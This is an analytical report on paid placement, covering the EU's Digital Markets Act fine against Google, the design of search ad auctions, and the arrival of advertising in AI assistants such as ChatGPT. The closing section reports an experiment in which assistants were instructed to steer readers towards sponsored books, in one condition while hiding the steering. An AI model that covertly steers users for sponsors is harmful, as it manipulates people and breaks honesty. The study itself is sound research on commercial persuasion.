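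Google had to comply with the Digital Markets Act from 7 March 2024. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined it €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restrictions on app developers (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The full decision on search, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games.

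According to PPC Land, the Commission had to establish three things for each service: that Google offers it within or alongside search results but as something distinct from search, that other companies offer something similar there, and that Google treats its own service better. Better treatment can mean a higher position, pictures, more information or more ways to interact. For example, a search for "play solitaire" brought up a game Google had programmed, with a button to start playing, while other companies' games appeared as ordinary results.

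Google's main defence was that these features are search results. The law allows results in any format, including direct answers, and Google argued that this covers a list of hotels with prices. The Commission agreed that results can take any format, but decided that a feature becomes a separate service if people can use it to compare offers with a view to buying, or to do something other than search, such as play a game. It also held that Google treats rivals unequally if it requires them, without justification, to become its business partners to get the same prominence, because that makes them suppliers to Google's own service.

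Unlike in the Google Shopping case, the Commission did not need to show any effect on competition, which saves a great deal of time. The Google Shopping decision took seven years and the courts took several more, and a small comparison site could go out of business while it waited.

The drawback is that the rule applies whether or not users are worse off. De Cornière and Taylor's model gives a reason to worry about shopping, where a favoured seller can raise its prices. It gives less reason to worry about a free translation box, which can save users a click, although rival translation sites lose visitors. The ban covers both. A regulator who thinks harm is common and slow to prove may still reasonably accept some mistakes of this kind.

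The fine was small, at about 0.13 per cent of Google's parent company's worldwide turnover in 2025, or roughly eleven hours of revenue. The law allowed up to 10 per cent, but the Commission took into account that this was one of its first decisions under the DMA. If Google doesn't comply, the Commission can charge it up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. At the maximum rate, about €49 million a day, these charges would exceed the original fine within ten days. Private claims may also cost Google more than the fine, since Klarna's damages alone were more than twice as large. Other companies were preparing claims within days of the decision, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026).

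Google began changing its search pages across the EU on 8 September 2026. Searches for hotels, flights and restaurants now show a specialised search service at the top, often a rival such as Booking.com or Expedia, followed by two more with less detail. Hotels, airlines and restaurants appear below in a row that no longer shows live prices, according to Clubic's *Face à Bruxelles, Google affirme avoir dû déprécier ses résultats de recherche*, and Google's algorithm still decides the order.

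Google called this the biggest reduction in quality in its search engine's history, according to Antena 3's *Google face cea mai mare schimbare a motorului său de căutare*. Google said it had tested the new pages on millions of Europeans, who were dissatisfied, reworded their searches more often and sometimes gave up. These are plausible signs of a worse product, but Google has an interest in the result and chose the design it tested. The Commission had let it either give rivals the same prominence as its own services or remove that prominence from its own services. A test of one design can't show how people would have reacted if Google had kept live prices and shown rivals' prices in the same way.

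Google also said the changes help online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses, and that an earlier DMA change had cut free, direct traffic to European businesses by 30 per cent. Hotels have different interests from the booking sites that charge them commission. In CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), rail, airline and hotel associations welcomed the Commission's decision but said it was still unclear how compliance would work.

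How much a traveller gains depends on how the booking site ranks its hotels, and the site earns money from the bookings. Article 6(5) may give her more sites to choose from, but it doesn't require any of them to put the hotel she would like best at the top.

The self-preferencing decision does not cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-written answers to searches. In July 2026 the Commission was still discussing with Google how the same principles should apply to them. In September Google could still appeal against the decision. By November it had appealed against two other DMA orders, which require it to share search data and to open Android to rival AI assistants, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

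## How did paid placement enter search results?

A platform can also profit from ranking other companies' products higher, as the shopbots did when they sold positions to merchants. This is called paid placement, and a result whose position nobody paid for is called organic. While Google was still a university project, its founders wrote that they doubted a search engine funded by advertising could keep its results impartial.

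In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When someone searched their prototype, Google, for "cellular phone", one of the top results was a study of how phones distract drivers. It ranked highly because the PageRank algorithm treated links as a kind of citation. A search engine that sold phone advertisements would have had trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

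The search engine OpenText had reportedly sold the top positions for particular searches. This caused an uproar, and OpenText soon stopped being a serious competitor. Brin and Page thought users would tolerate less blatant bias, such as a small bonus for friendly companies and a small penalty for their rivals. A search engine could also profit by omitting results. Brin and Page had noticed that one major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement tied to that search, which it wouldn't have needed if the results had been better.

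They accepted that some companies would always have a reason to advertise, such as those with something genuinely new. But they concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and academic.

### GoTo's auction

In the mid-1990s websites mostly charged advertisers for every thousand times an ad was shown, under individually negotiated contracts that cost at least a few thousand dollars a month. According to *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006), GoTo, a search company later renamed Overture, introduced an alternative in 1997. An advertiser could bid on a word such as "Hawaii" and pay only when somebody clicked. GoTo listed the advertisers from the highest bid to the lowest and charged each one its own bid. It later supplied advertisements to Yahoo and MSN.

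Charging advertisers the amount they bid made the auction unstable. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, the top position brings 200 clicks an hour and the second brings 100. A click is worth $10 to the first advertiser, $4 to the second and $2 to the third. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to secure a position, so the first bids $2.02 to stay on top. The second then bids $2.03, and so on. Once the price passes about $3, the second advertiser makes more from 100 clicks at $2.01 than from 200 at the higher price, so it lowers its bid to $2.01 and the cycle starts again. Advertisers bought software to keep changing their bids, and those who reacted fastest had an advantage.

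Google began selling text advertisements in 2000, which it labelled and kept apart from the organic results. In February 2002 it introduced its own pay-per-click auction, which changed GoTo's design in two ways. Winners no longer paid the full amount they bid, so they gained nothing by constantly lowering their bids, and the highest bid no longer guaranteed the top position.

### How relevance changes the price

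Google's auction has three steps. Each advertiser states the most it will pay for a click. Google multiplies that bid by a quality score, which at first was simply its estimate of how likely people were to click on the advertisement. It then ranks the advertisements by the result and charges each winner just enough to keep its place:

price per click = (next advertiser's bid × next advertiser's quality) / own quality

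Suppose three advertisers compete for two positions. The example leaves out the extra cent that winners usually pay, and the effect of position on clicks.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Bid × chance | Position | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 2% | 8 cents | Second | $3.00 |
| B | $3 | 5% | 15 cents | First | $1.60 |
| C | $1 | 6% | 6 cents | Not shown | – |

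B comes first despite bidding less than A. B pays $1.60 because 5 per cent of $1.60 is 8 cents, which matches A's score. To overtake B, A would have to bid more than $7.50. An advertiser with a 0.1 per cent chance of a click would have to bid more than $150, so irrelevant advertisements rarely reach the top.

Money still affects the ranking, though. A can have the top position if it is willing to pay $7.50 a click, even though people are less than half as likely to click on its advertisement as on B's. People would be most likely to click on C's advertisement, but it isn't shown. The study of distracted drivers would do even worse, because its publishers have nothing to sell and would bid zero, which gives a score of zero whatever the quality.

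Rewarding relevance also suited Google. A bid multiplied by the chance of a click is the most Google could earn, on average, from showing the advertisement once. In the example, putting B first earns an average of 8 cents per showing (5 per cent of $1.60). Yahoo, which ranked by bids alone in 2006, would have put A first at $3 a click and earned 6 cents. The weighting helps users by removing advertisements they would ignore, but the score is still an estimate of revenue.

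Google later added other factors to the quality score, which made it harder for advertisers to see why they paid what they did. By 2005 auctions of this kind supplied more than 98 per cent of Google's $6.14 billion revenue.

### Disclosure without a limit

In July 2001 a campaign group, Commercial Alert, complained to the FTC about seven search companies, including Microsoft and AOL Time Warner but not Google. It alleged that they were inserting advertisements into their results without telling users. The FTC's staff (2002) replied that search engines had traditionally ranked by relevance, so people could reasonably expect impartial results. The staff therefore said that any site that had paid for a higher position needed a clear label.

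Of the 12 search sites these companies ran, 11 already kept paid results separate. The staff thought labels such as "Sponsored Links" were promising, but found "Spotlight" and "Resources" too ambiguous. They also considered paid inclusion, in which a site pays to enter the pool of pages a search engine can show, or to have its pages checked more often. They thought this could help users by giving them more choice, as long as it didn't distort the ranking. But none of the companies that used it explained it adequately. The staff recommended no action against the seven companies and did not decide whether they had broken the law.

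The letter dealt with disclosure and set no limit on advertising. A search engine that listed only paying sites would satisfy it by making that clear.

Eleven years later, the FTC wrote to about two dozen search engines because it had seen "a decline in compliance", according to The Next Web's *FTC tells search engines to better distinguish between search results and advertisements* (2013). The shading behind advertisements had become fainter. A journalist who had covered search since 1996 had already complained that the agency seemed to be failing to enforce its guidelines, in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*. eWeek reported that in its new guidelines the FTC asked for prominent shading or another visual cue, plus a text label that was explicit, large enough to notice and close to the advertisement. Engle (2013), who ran the FTC's advertising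 division, asked specialised search sites in a covering letter to make clear if their results depended even partly on payment.

### The changing page

Google soon dropped the shading and put a small yellow "Ad" label beside each advertisement. It later made the label green, then black, and in 2022 changed the word to "Sponsored". In 2016 it removed text advertisements from the right-hand side of the page on computers and raised the maximum number above the organic results from three to four for strongly commercial searches. A page could therefore have fewer advertisements in total but require users to scroll further to reach the first organic result.

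Amazon's sponsored listings are harder to tell apart from organic results than Google's text advertisements are. A text advertisement on Google carries a message its advertiser wrote, but sponsored products on shopping sites usually have the same format as other products and appear among them. On Amazon, they spread from separate spots to the top and middle of the search results. In its 2023 lawsuit, the FTC alleges that Amazon knowingly showed more irrelevant advertisements, which employees called "defects", because the revenue outweighed the sales it lost by annoying shoppers.

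Sellers may have to advertise to keep their place on the page. Suppose a kettle maker ranks second in Amazon's organic results and three rivals buy positions above it. If it pays $1 a click to get back to the top and one in ten people who click buys a kettle, advertising costs it $10 a sale. It can accept a lower profit or raise its price. Amazon collects the advertising fee on top of its commission.

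### Who notices the advertisements?

In a 2002 Consumers Union survey, cited in the FTC's first letter, 60 per cent of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took payment for prominent positions. In a BBC survey, 71 per cent of British users had not. Once they knew, 80 per cent of the Americans said it was important for search engines to disclose the payments. But 56 per cent said clear disclosure would make no difference to whether they used a search engine, and only 30 per cent said it would make them less likely to. This suggests that a search engine could have taken payment openly without losing most of its users.

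People may know that search engines sell positions and still not recognise an advertisement on the page. In its 2013 letter, the FTC said that nearly half of searchers did not distinguish advertisements at the top of the page from organic results (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *FTC warns Google, Yahoo, and Bing against 'deceiving' users*). Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, traces this figure to a 2012 survey by SEObook, a trade site. The survey predates Google's current labels, so it is a poor guide to how many people recognise advertisements now.

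An experiment gives better evidence that wording matters. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, changed the labels on search advertisements for a random group of users. People who saw "Paid Advertisements" clicked on 25 per cent fewer of them than people who saw "Sponsored links", and 27 per cent fewer than people who saw "Ads". Some of the lost clicks may have come from people who didn't realise they were clicking on advertisements, and others from people who would have found the advertisement useful but were put off by the blunter label. Either way, a search engine that charges by the click has a financial reason to avoid the plainest wording.

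Nair and Sahni (2016) found that restaurants on a search site attracted more business when people could tell that their listings were advertisements. This may be because a restaurant gains more from advertising if it expects customers to return, which makes the advertisement a sign of quality. By contrast, *Quality Certificates Alleviate Consumer Aversion to Sponsored Search Advertising* reports that shoppers on a large shopping site were averse to sponsored listings, but less so when the listings carried a quality certificate.

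### Do searchers want fewer advertisements?

The best argument for search advertising is that it brings unknown sellers to people's attention. Search engines judge a site partly by how many others link to it, and a good new site may wait a long time for links. Its owner, who knows the site is good, can pay to be seen in the meantime. In *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages*, Sahni and Zhang (2020) ran an experiment on 3.3 million American users of a large search engine to test whether search ads benefit them.

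*What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Kinni, 2024) describes a two-month experiment in 2017 in which a search engine showed half of its users the usual advertisements. For the other half, it raised the score an advertisement needed to appear in the main column, which moved 17 per cent of those advertisements to the side of the page. Nothing else about the results changed.

The group that saw the usual advertisements clicked on 4.20 per cent more advertisements and 0.78 per cent fewer organic results, and made 2.47 per cent more searches. The newest tenth of websites received 10 per cent more traffic, and the search engine earned an estimated 4.3 to 14.6 per cent more.

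People also came back for more separate sessions, and the difference lasted after the experiment ended, so the extra searches probably weren't just a sign that people were struggling to find what they wanted. The difference was larger among people who had previously searched for a rival search engine, who could presumably have left most easily. These results are evidence against the view that people merely put up with search advertisements in return for a free service.

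The experiment compared the level of advertising in 2017 with a slightly lower one, so it does not show that people would welcome many more advertisements. The researchers also had to exclude frequent users because of an error in assigning people to the two groups. Kinni reports that reactions were strongest among people who searched least often, so the average effect across all users was probably smaller than the one measured. Sahni told Kinni that not all search advertisements are good.

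Sahni and Zhang also found that advertisements helped more when the organic results had attracted few clicks in the past or kept linking to the same site. This supports their view that advertisements fill gaps in the organic results. It also fits Brin and Page's example of an airline whose advertisement was valuable because the organic results were poor. The experiment kept the organic results the same for both groups, so it can't show whether advertising revenue makes a search company less willing to improve them.

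### Was the organic ranking altered?

The American government's monopoly case against Google made some of the company's internal decisions public. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. He found that the company had raised the prices of text ads through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks to its ad auctions", as quoted in AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286-Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google*. Jerry Dischler, a Google advertising executive, had testified that some of these changes raised prices by about 5 per cent. Google's advertising revenue grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, though people were also making more searches.

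The court also found that advertisers now received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching, according to passages in the court slides headed Mark Israel, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. These findings show that Google used its power over advertisers, but they provide little evidence of what it did to the organic results.

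Two other pieces of evidence come closer to showing that Google reordered organic results to sell more advertisements, but neither does, and Mehta did not find that it had. In a 2019 email that became public through the case, Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that his team was becoming too involved with advertising, which shows that people responsible for organic search felt commercial pressure. The ruling also describes a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing revenue, which suggests that the fear of losing users was a weak restraint.

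Search therefore sets a narrower precedent than Brin and Page predicted. Google kept paid and organic results formally separate, but it made them look more alike and gave advertisements more of the space at the top. When four advertisements appear above the organic results, the top organic result is the fifth item on the page, although its organic rank hasn't changed. Anyone can see that on the page, but a small ranking bonus for friendly companies, or a gap in the organic results that nobody fixes because an advertisement fills it, would be much harder to detect. The fact that neither has been found is therefore only weak evidence that neither happened.

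## Will assistants funded by advertising move towards paid placement?

Google kept its organic results formally separate from its advertisements, even as it gave the advertisements more of the page. Companies that sell advertising in AI assistants have started with the same separation. If someone asks ChatGPT which tent to buy, a tent maker can pay for a labelled advertisement below the answer. According to OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, the tent maker can't pay for a recommendation in the answer itself. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the assistant writes a new answer each time.

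### What ChatGPT sells

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with adults in the United States on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisers would learn how many people saw or clicked on an advertisement but would not see anyone's conversations. Users could avoid advertisements by paying for a higher plan, or by accepting fewer messages a day on the Free plan.

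OpenAI's advertising business had reached an annual run rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), up from $100 million in March (eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*). A run rate projects the current pace over a whole year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from advertising. By late October the programme covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

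The first advertisements looked much like those in search. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a labelled conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) repeats OpenAI's example of a shopper who wants to know whether a dining table will fit in her room. The brand chooses the material the agent draws on, such as a list of its products, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*.

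The agent acts for the seller of the table and is labelled as such. But if another shop's round table would fit the shopper's room better, the agent has no reason to mention it and may not have the information. OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from her conversation with ChatGPT, so she can go back and ask ChatGPT for alternatives.

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (5 October 2026) introduced advertisements with large pictures. Asianet Newsable reported that they would appear while people used ChatGPT to generate images, starting with a small American test later that month. OpenAI also announced pilots in which outside firms check that advertisements don't appear alongside unsuitable conversations. These checks protect the brands but don't test whether the brands influence ChatGPT's answers.

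### Other assistants

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares what the main companies had documented by May 2026.

| Service | Advertising and shopping, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and, in some countries, within the AI-written answer, chosen by Google's existing auctions |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation |
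| Meta AI | A shopping mode; conversations may help personalise advertisements across Meta's platforms; no disclosed paid places in the conversation |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchases; advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No advertisements, no influence from advertisers and no unrequested product placements |

Google came closest to putting advertisements inside an answer, though it still sold them as separate units. Perplexity once suggested sponsored follow-up questions to users but reportedly phased them out.

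Meta can profit from conversations with its assistant without placing advertisements in them. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may later see boots advertised on Instagram. Meta doesn't need to change the answer for this to work, but it has a reason to welcome conversations that reveal what people might buy.

### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

On 21 October two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, published an account of how ChatGPT selects ads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes their example, in which a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes a search query, such as "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two subjects.

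The system also converts the conversation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for advertisements with similar embeddings. It removes those that break its policies, have used up their budgets or duplicate others, and scores the rest for relevance and likely engagement. The strongest candidates enter an auction. A final check can drop an advertisement that is unsuitable or arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the winner.

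AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, based on interviews with OpenAI's staff, says the orchestrator first checks whether an advertisement would be useful to the user, then considers its value to the advertiser and makes the final decision. EconoTimes says an auction tool, not the model, determines the placement and price. The difference matters for auditing because a fixed auction rule is easier to test than a model's judgement.

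In its help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price, and recommends that advertisers paying by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. The page gives no formula. If OpenAI multiplies bids by relevance, much as Google does with its quality score, a small company that makes shoes for people with feet of different sizes could beat a famous brand that bids more. The famous brand could still win by raising its bid enough.

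Asad Awan, who leads the product, told AdExchanger that connecting niche advertisers with people who would love their products was the "whole point". The system estimates how well they match partly by predicting clicks and purchases, so its measure of user value depends on behaviour, as in a ranked feed.

The advertising system uses different models and code from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers. If this account is accurate, a bid can't affect an answer as the assistant writes it. Buchodi, an independent researcher, recorded the data that ChatGPT sent to phones whose owners had agreed to take part. *How ChatGPT serves ads* supports this account by showing that advertisements arrive as separate objects in the same stream as the answer. One account received six advertisements in six conversations, each loosely matched to the topic, such as an offer to deliver Chinese food in a conversation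 about visiting Beijing.

Separate code wouldn't stop OpenAI from training the answering model in ways that suit advertisers, for example by rewarding answers that lead to shopping. These accounts contain no evidence that it has done so, but recordings of what reaches the phone couldn't reveal such training.

### What a label can't show

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a change in the chance that the assistant recommends a product, or that the user selects it:

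influence = P(product, with the intervention) − P(product, without it)

Both probabilities are for the same user in the same situation. Qiu and Mei sort influence into four tiers by what the intervention changes. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Tier | Example | What could carry a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Product mention | An answer names a tent because its maker paid | The name of the tent |
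| Framing | An answer about tiredness stresses vitamin deficiency over lifestyle because supplement makers paid | No particular phrase |
| Redirection | A travel agent program searches Expedia and not Booking.com because Expedia paid | The choice of site, if the user can see it |
| Preference shaping | Over many conversations, an assistant treats one brand as the standard of quality | No single answer |

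Framing can help a company even if nobody pays for its name to appear. Suppose people ask an assistant how to get fitter, and it suggests home equipment in 20 per cent of its answers. Half of those answers recommend the leading maker's treadmill, so the treadmill appears in 10 per cent of all answers. The maker then pays for the assistant to suggest equipment in 40 per cent of answers. Its treadmill now appears in 20 per cent of all answers, although the share of equipment answers that recommend it is still half.

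Every statement in those answers could be true. To detect the influence, someone would have to compare them with the answers the assistant would have given without the payment, which users never see. Models also favour some options without being paid to, so an answer that favours treadmills is not by itself evidence that anyone paid for it.

Redirection can be even harder to notice when an assistant acts for the user. A search engine that demotes Booking.com still lists it, but an assistant that searches only Expedia leaves out every offer found elsewhere. Preference shaping would be the hardest to trace, since it might begin with a brand stored in the assistant's memory and affect many later conversations. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence of commercial preference shaping in real services, and they accept that commercial influence can help people find things they want. They argue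 that labels and existing detection methods work best for product mentions, while the other tiers may do more to undermine a person's own choice.

### Auctions inside the answer

Researchers have already designed ways to sell influence over the text itself. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, calculating how likely each possible next piece is. In 2024 Dütting and colleagues proposed auctions for influence over each piece, one of several designs that Qiu and Mei review.

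In a simplified version, each advertiser has a model that gives higher probabilities to wording that favours the advertiser, and the system averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids. Suppose a resort bids $3 and an airline bids $1, so their models have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The resort's model gives the resort's name an 80 per cent chance of coming next, and the airline's model gives it 10 per cent. The combined chance is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10, or 62.5 per cent. If the airline also bids $3, the combined chance falls to 45 per cent. The bids affect every word, so no sentence can be singled out as the advertisement.

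Hajiaghayi and colleagues proposed selling sections of an answer to advertisers. For each section, the system retrieves an advertisement according to its bid and relevance, and the model writes it into the text. Other designs produce the answer first and insert the advertisement afterwards. This would make the effect of payment much easier to check, because the company could keep the original answer and show what changed.

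As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no working service that had disclosed an open auction for placement in the text of its answers. They thought companies were cautious partly because paid influence on answers is hard to disclose and audit.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the sceptics

OpenAI argues that most people will never pay for ChatGPT and that advertisements can give them a better free service. According to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation, ranks user trust first, user value second and advertiser value third. He said some partners had asked for things OpenAI wouldn't do. In March the company reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI chose the measures, and people can't lose trust because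 of influence they don't notice.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has pledged to keep advertising out of its assistant, and it uses that policy to market Claude. Its Super Bowl commercials in February mocked the idea of a trainer or therapist who breaks off to promote a product. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and daily users rose 11 per cent after the game. The publicity probably accounts for some of this, so we can't tell from the figures how many people chose Claude because it had no advertisements. They do show that Anthropic's position can be good business as well as a matter of principle. The pledge costs Anthropic less while customers pay for Claude and some of them value the lack of advertising, but it could become harder to keep if revenue fell short.

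Sceptics expect commercial pressure to weaken OpenAI's rules. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* cites Facebook's privacy promises, which preceded the harvesting of data on up to 87 million people, and Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". These precedents are a good reason not to rely on a company's stated intentions, but they are less useful for predicting what will change, because neither company's failure was selling organic answers.

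The pressure to increase advertising revenue is easier to document. Axios reported that OpenAI's internal targets were $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, figures repeated in Digiday's *OpenAI is already building the org chart of a mature ad business*. Even if OpenAI had earned at its August pace since the first day of the test, it would have made only about $560 million by the end of August. It would then have needed an annual run rate of nearly $6 billion for the rest of the year to reach the 2026 target. The 2030 target implies about $83 a year from each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with less than $1 at the August pace.

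### When does more advertising pay?

A company can increase its advertising without breaking a promise. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a platform that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. Advertising earns more when the service is good, but it also makes the service less useful. For example, a recommendation may fit the user less well, or she may withhold details because she worries about privacy.

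The platform doesn't know how much each person values quality. If it improves a cheap plan, some people who would have bought an expensive one may switch to it, so the platform has to allow for that loss. The model does this by replacing a person's valuation, θ, with a "virtual value":

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of people whose valuation is θ or lower, and f(θ) measures how many people are close to θ. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, v is 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half. A platform funded only by subscriptions would therefore offer those people nothing useful. Advertising can make it profitable to serve them, which supports OpenAI's argument about access.

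A simplified example with fixed quality shows when advertising would spread to people who value the service more. Suppose advertising removes 3 units of quality from a person's plan and earns the platform $1.50. For someone with a valuation of 0.9, v is 0.8. Advertising would cost the platform 0.8 × 3, or $2.40, in lost subscription revenue, so it keeps her plan free of advertisements. For someone with a valuation of 0.7, v is 0.4 and the loss is $1.20, so the platform shows her advertisements. It does the same for everyone with a valuation below 0.75. If advertisers paid $2.40 per person, that cutoff would rise to 0.9.

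This example assumes that users know how much the advertising harms them. If they noticed only half the harm, the loss on the person who values the service at 0.9 would fall from $2.40 to $1.20, and the platform would gain by advertising to her at the original price. Platforms therefore have more reason to sell influence that users can't see, because it puts less subscription revenue at risk.

In the full model, some people on heavily advertised plans are better off than they would be if the platform sold only subscriptions, while people on partly advertised and ad-free plans are worse off. Because the partly advertised plans get worse, people on the ad-free plan are less inclined to switch to one, and the platform can charge them more for the same service. A moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers as a group better off than either a ban or no limit. In one extension, if advertising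 returns are high enough, the platform drops the ad-free plan and gives everyone the same quality and a full load of advertising.

Ji and colleagues assume a platform with no rivals. ChatGPT's users can switch to Claude or Gemini, which should make it riskier for OpenAI to degrade its paid plans. Cheaper computing would also change the result. The platform could show some users fewer advertisements and still earn more from advertising overall, because a better service would make the remaining advertisements more valuable.

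### How far search is a guide

OpenAI risks more from paid placement than Google did, because users who leave may cancel subscriptions. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion in 2025, before it sold any advertisements, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news summary of the February test. Its advertising run rate in August 2026 was 5 per cent of that figure, whereas search advertising supplied nearly all of Google's revenue in 2005. But this risk restrains OpenAI less with the people who see the advertisements, since most of them pay nothing. If they left, OpenAI would lose any subscriptions they might have bought later, and many of them may never subscribe.

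A written answer also gives the user less to compare. A search page with four advertisements at the top still has organic results further down. An assistant may name three tents out of hundreds, and if an advertiser paid to replace one of them, the user wouldn't see the tent that was left out. She could ask for more options, but the same assistant would choose those too.

The history of search therefore makes it likely that advertising in assistants will become more prominent. It is much weaker evidence that companies will sell recommendations inside their assistants' answers, partly because Google made so much money selling the space around its search results.

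### Signs of drift

ChatGPT's advertising has already changed a good deal since February.

| Subject | February 2026 | By late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of advertisement | The one most relevant to the chat comes first | An auction weighs bids by relevance |
| Targeting | A promise of guardrails against narrow targeting | Advertisers can target particular people by email address or phone number |
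| Mental health | No advertisements near the topic | Potentially acceptable when someone is learning about mental illness in general |
| Format | A labelled unit below the answer | Also sponsored conversations and pictures during image generation |
| Advertisers' access to chats | Total views and clicks only | Still no reports on individual prompts |
| Answers | Advertisements have no influence | OpenAI says the same |

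OpenAI said in February that it would expand its ad formats and topics, so not all of these changes break a promise. Some may be harmless, such as letting a shop reach its existing customers. But they all give advertisers more opportunities, and they happened within nine months. OpenAI's engineers call showing no advertisement "an ordinary, successful outcome", but the company has signed deals with two advertising firms to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

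Changes to the remaining promises would be more serious. One would be advertisements on the Plus plan, since *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that OpenAI promised always to offer an ad-free plan but did not rule out advertisements on other paid plans. Other signs would be fainter labels and reports telling advertisers what individual users had asked. If OpenAI took a commission on purchases, it would have a reason to recommend the shops that paid it, even if none of them bought an advertisement.

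Outsiders could test an assistant's answers for paid product mentions. Suppose a tent maker appears in 20 per cent of answers about tents before it starts advertising and 26 per cent afterwards, while similar makers that don't advertise stay at 20 per cent. With 2,000 answers for each group at each date, chance would rarely produce such a gap. But the maker might have earned the extra mentions through wider publicity, or by rewriting its web pages to suit the assistant. In one experiment that Qiu and Mei cite, manipulated web pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. A gap would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove payment. The test would also miss framing that helped every tent maker equally.

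American legislators have started with advertising to children. According to Ji and colleagues, Senator Edward Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in 2026 to stop companies from advertising to minors through chatbots. He also asked seven large AI companies what safeguards they had for advertising. OpenAI already withholds advertisements from accounts it believes belong to people under 18, so for ChatGPT such a ban would mostly make this policy a legal requirement.

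In a 2002 letter, FTC staff told search engines that they should clearly label paid positions in their results. For adults, that principle could extend to a tent maker that pays for a mention in an assistant's answer. It would be harder to apply to an industry that pays for a change of emphasis. To enforce a rule against that, a regulator would need to see how the assistant's developer had trained and instructed the model, or compare the model's answers with and without the payment.

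## How far can a sponsored assistant steer its user's choices?

Experiments can compare an assistant's advice with and without a sponsor's influence because the researchers decide which products are sponsored. In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, though no publisher had paid, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the others. Participants expected to receive the book they chose.

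Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The assistant showed its suggestions in a row, with the sponsored book first. For one group, it described every book neutrally. For the other three, the researchers instructed it to steer people towards the sponsored books. One of these three groups was also warned in advance and saw "Sponsored" labels. For another, the researchers told the assistant to hide the steering.

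| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, and people picked them at close to that rate when they came first in search results. Putting them first in a chat added about 4 points more, which could easily be chance, so talking to an assistant did little by itself to make people easier to steer. The rate rose sharply when the same assistant, showing books in the same order, argued for the sponsored ones. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

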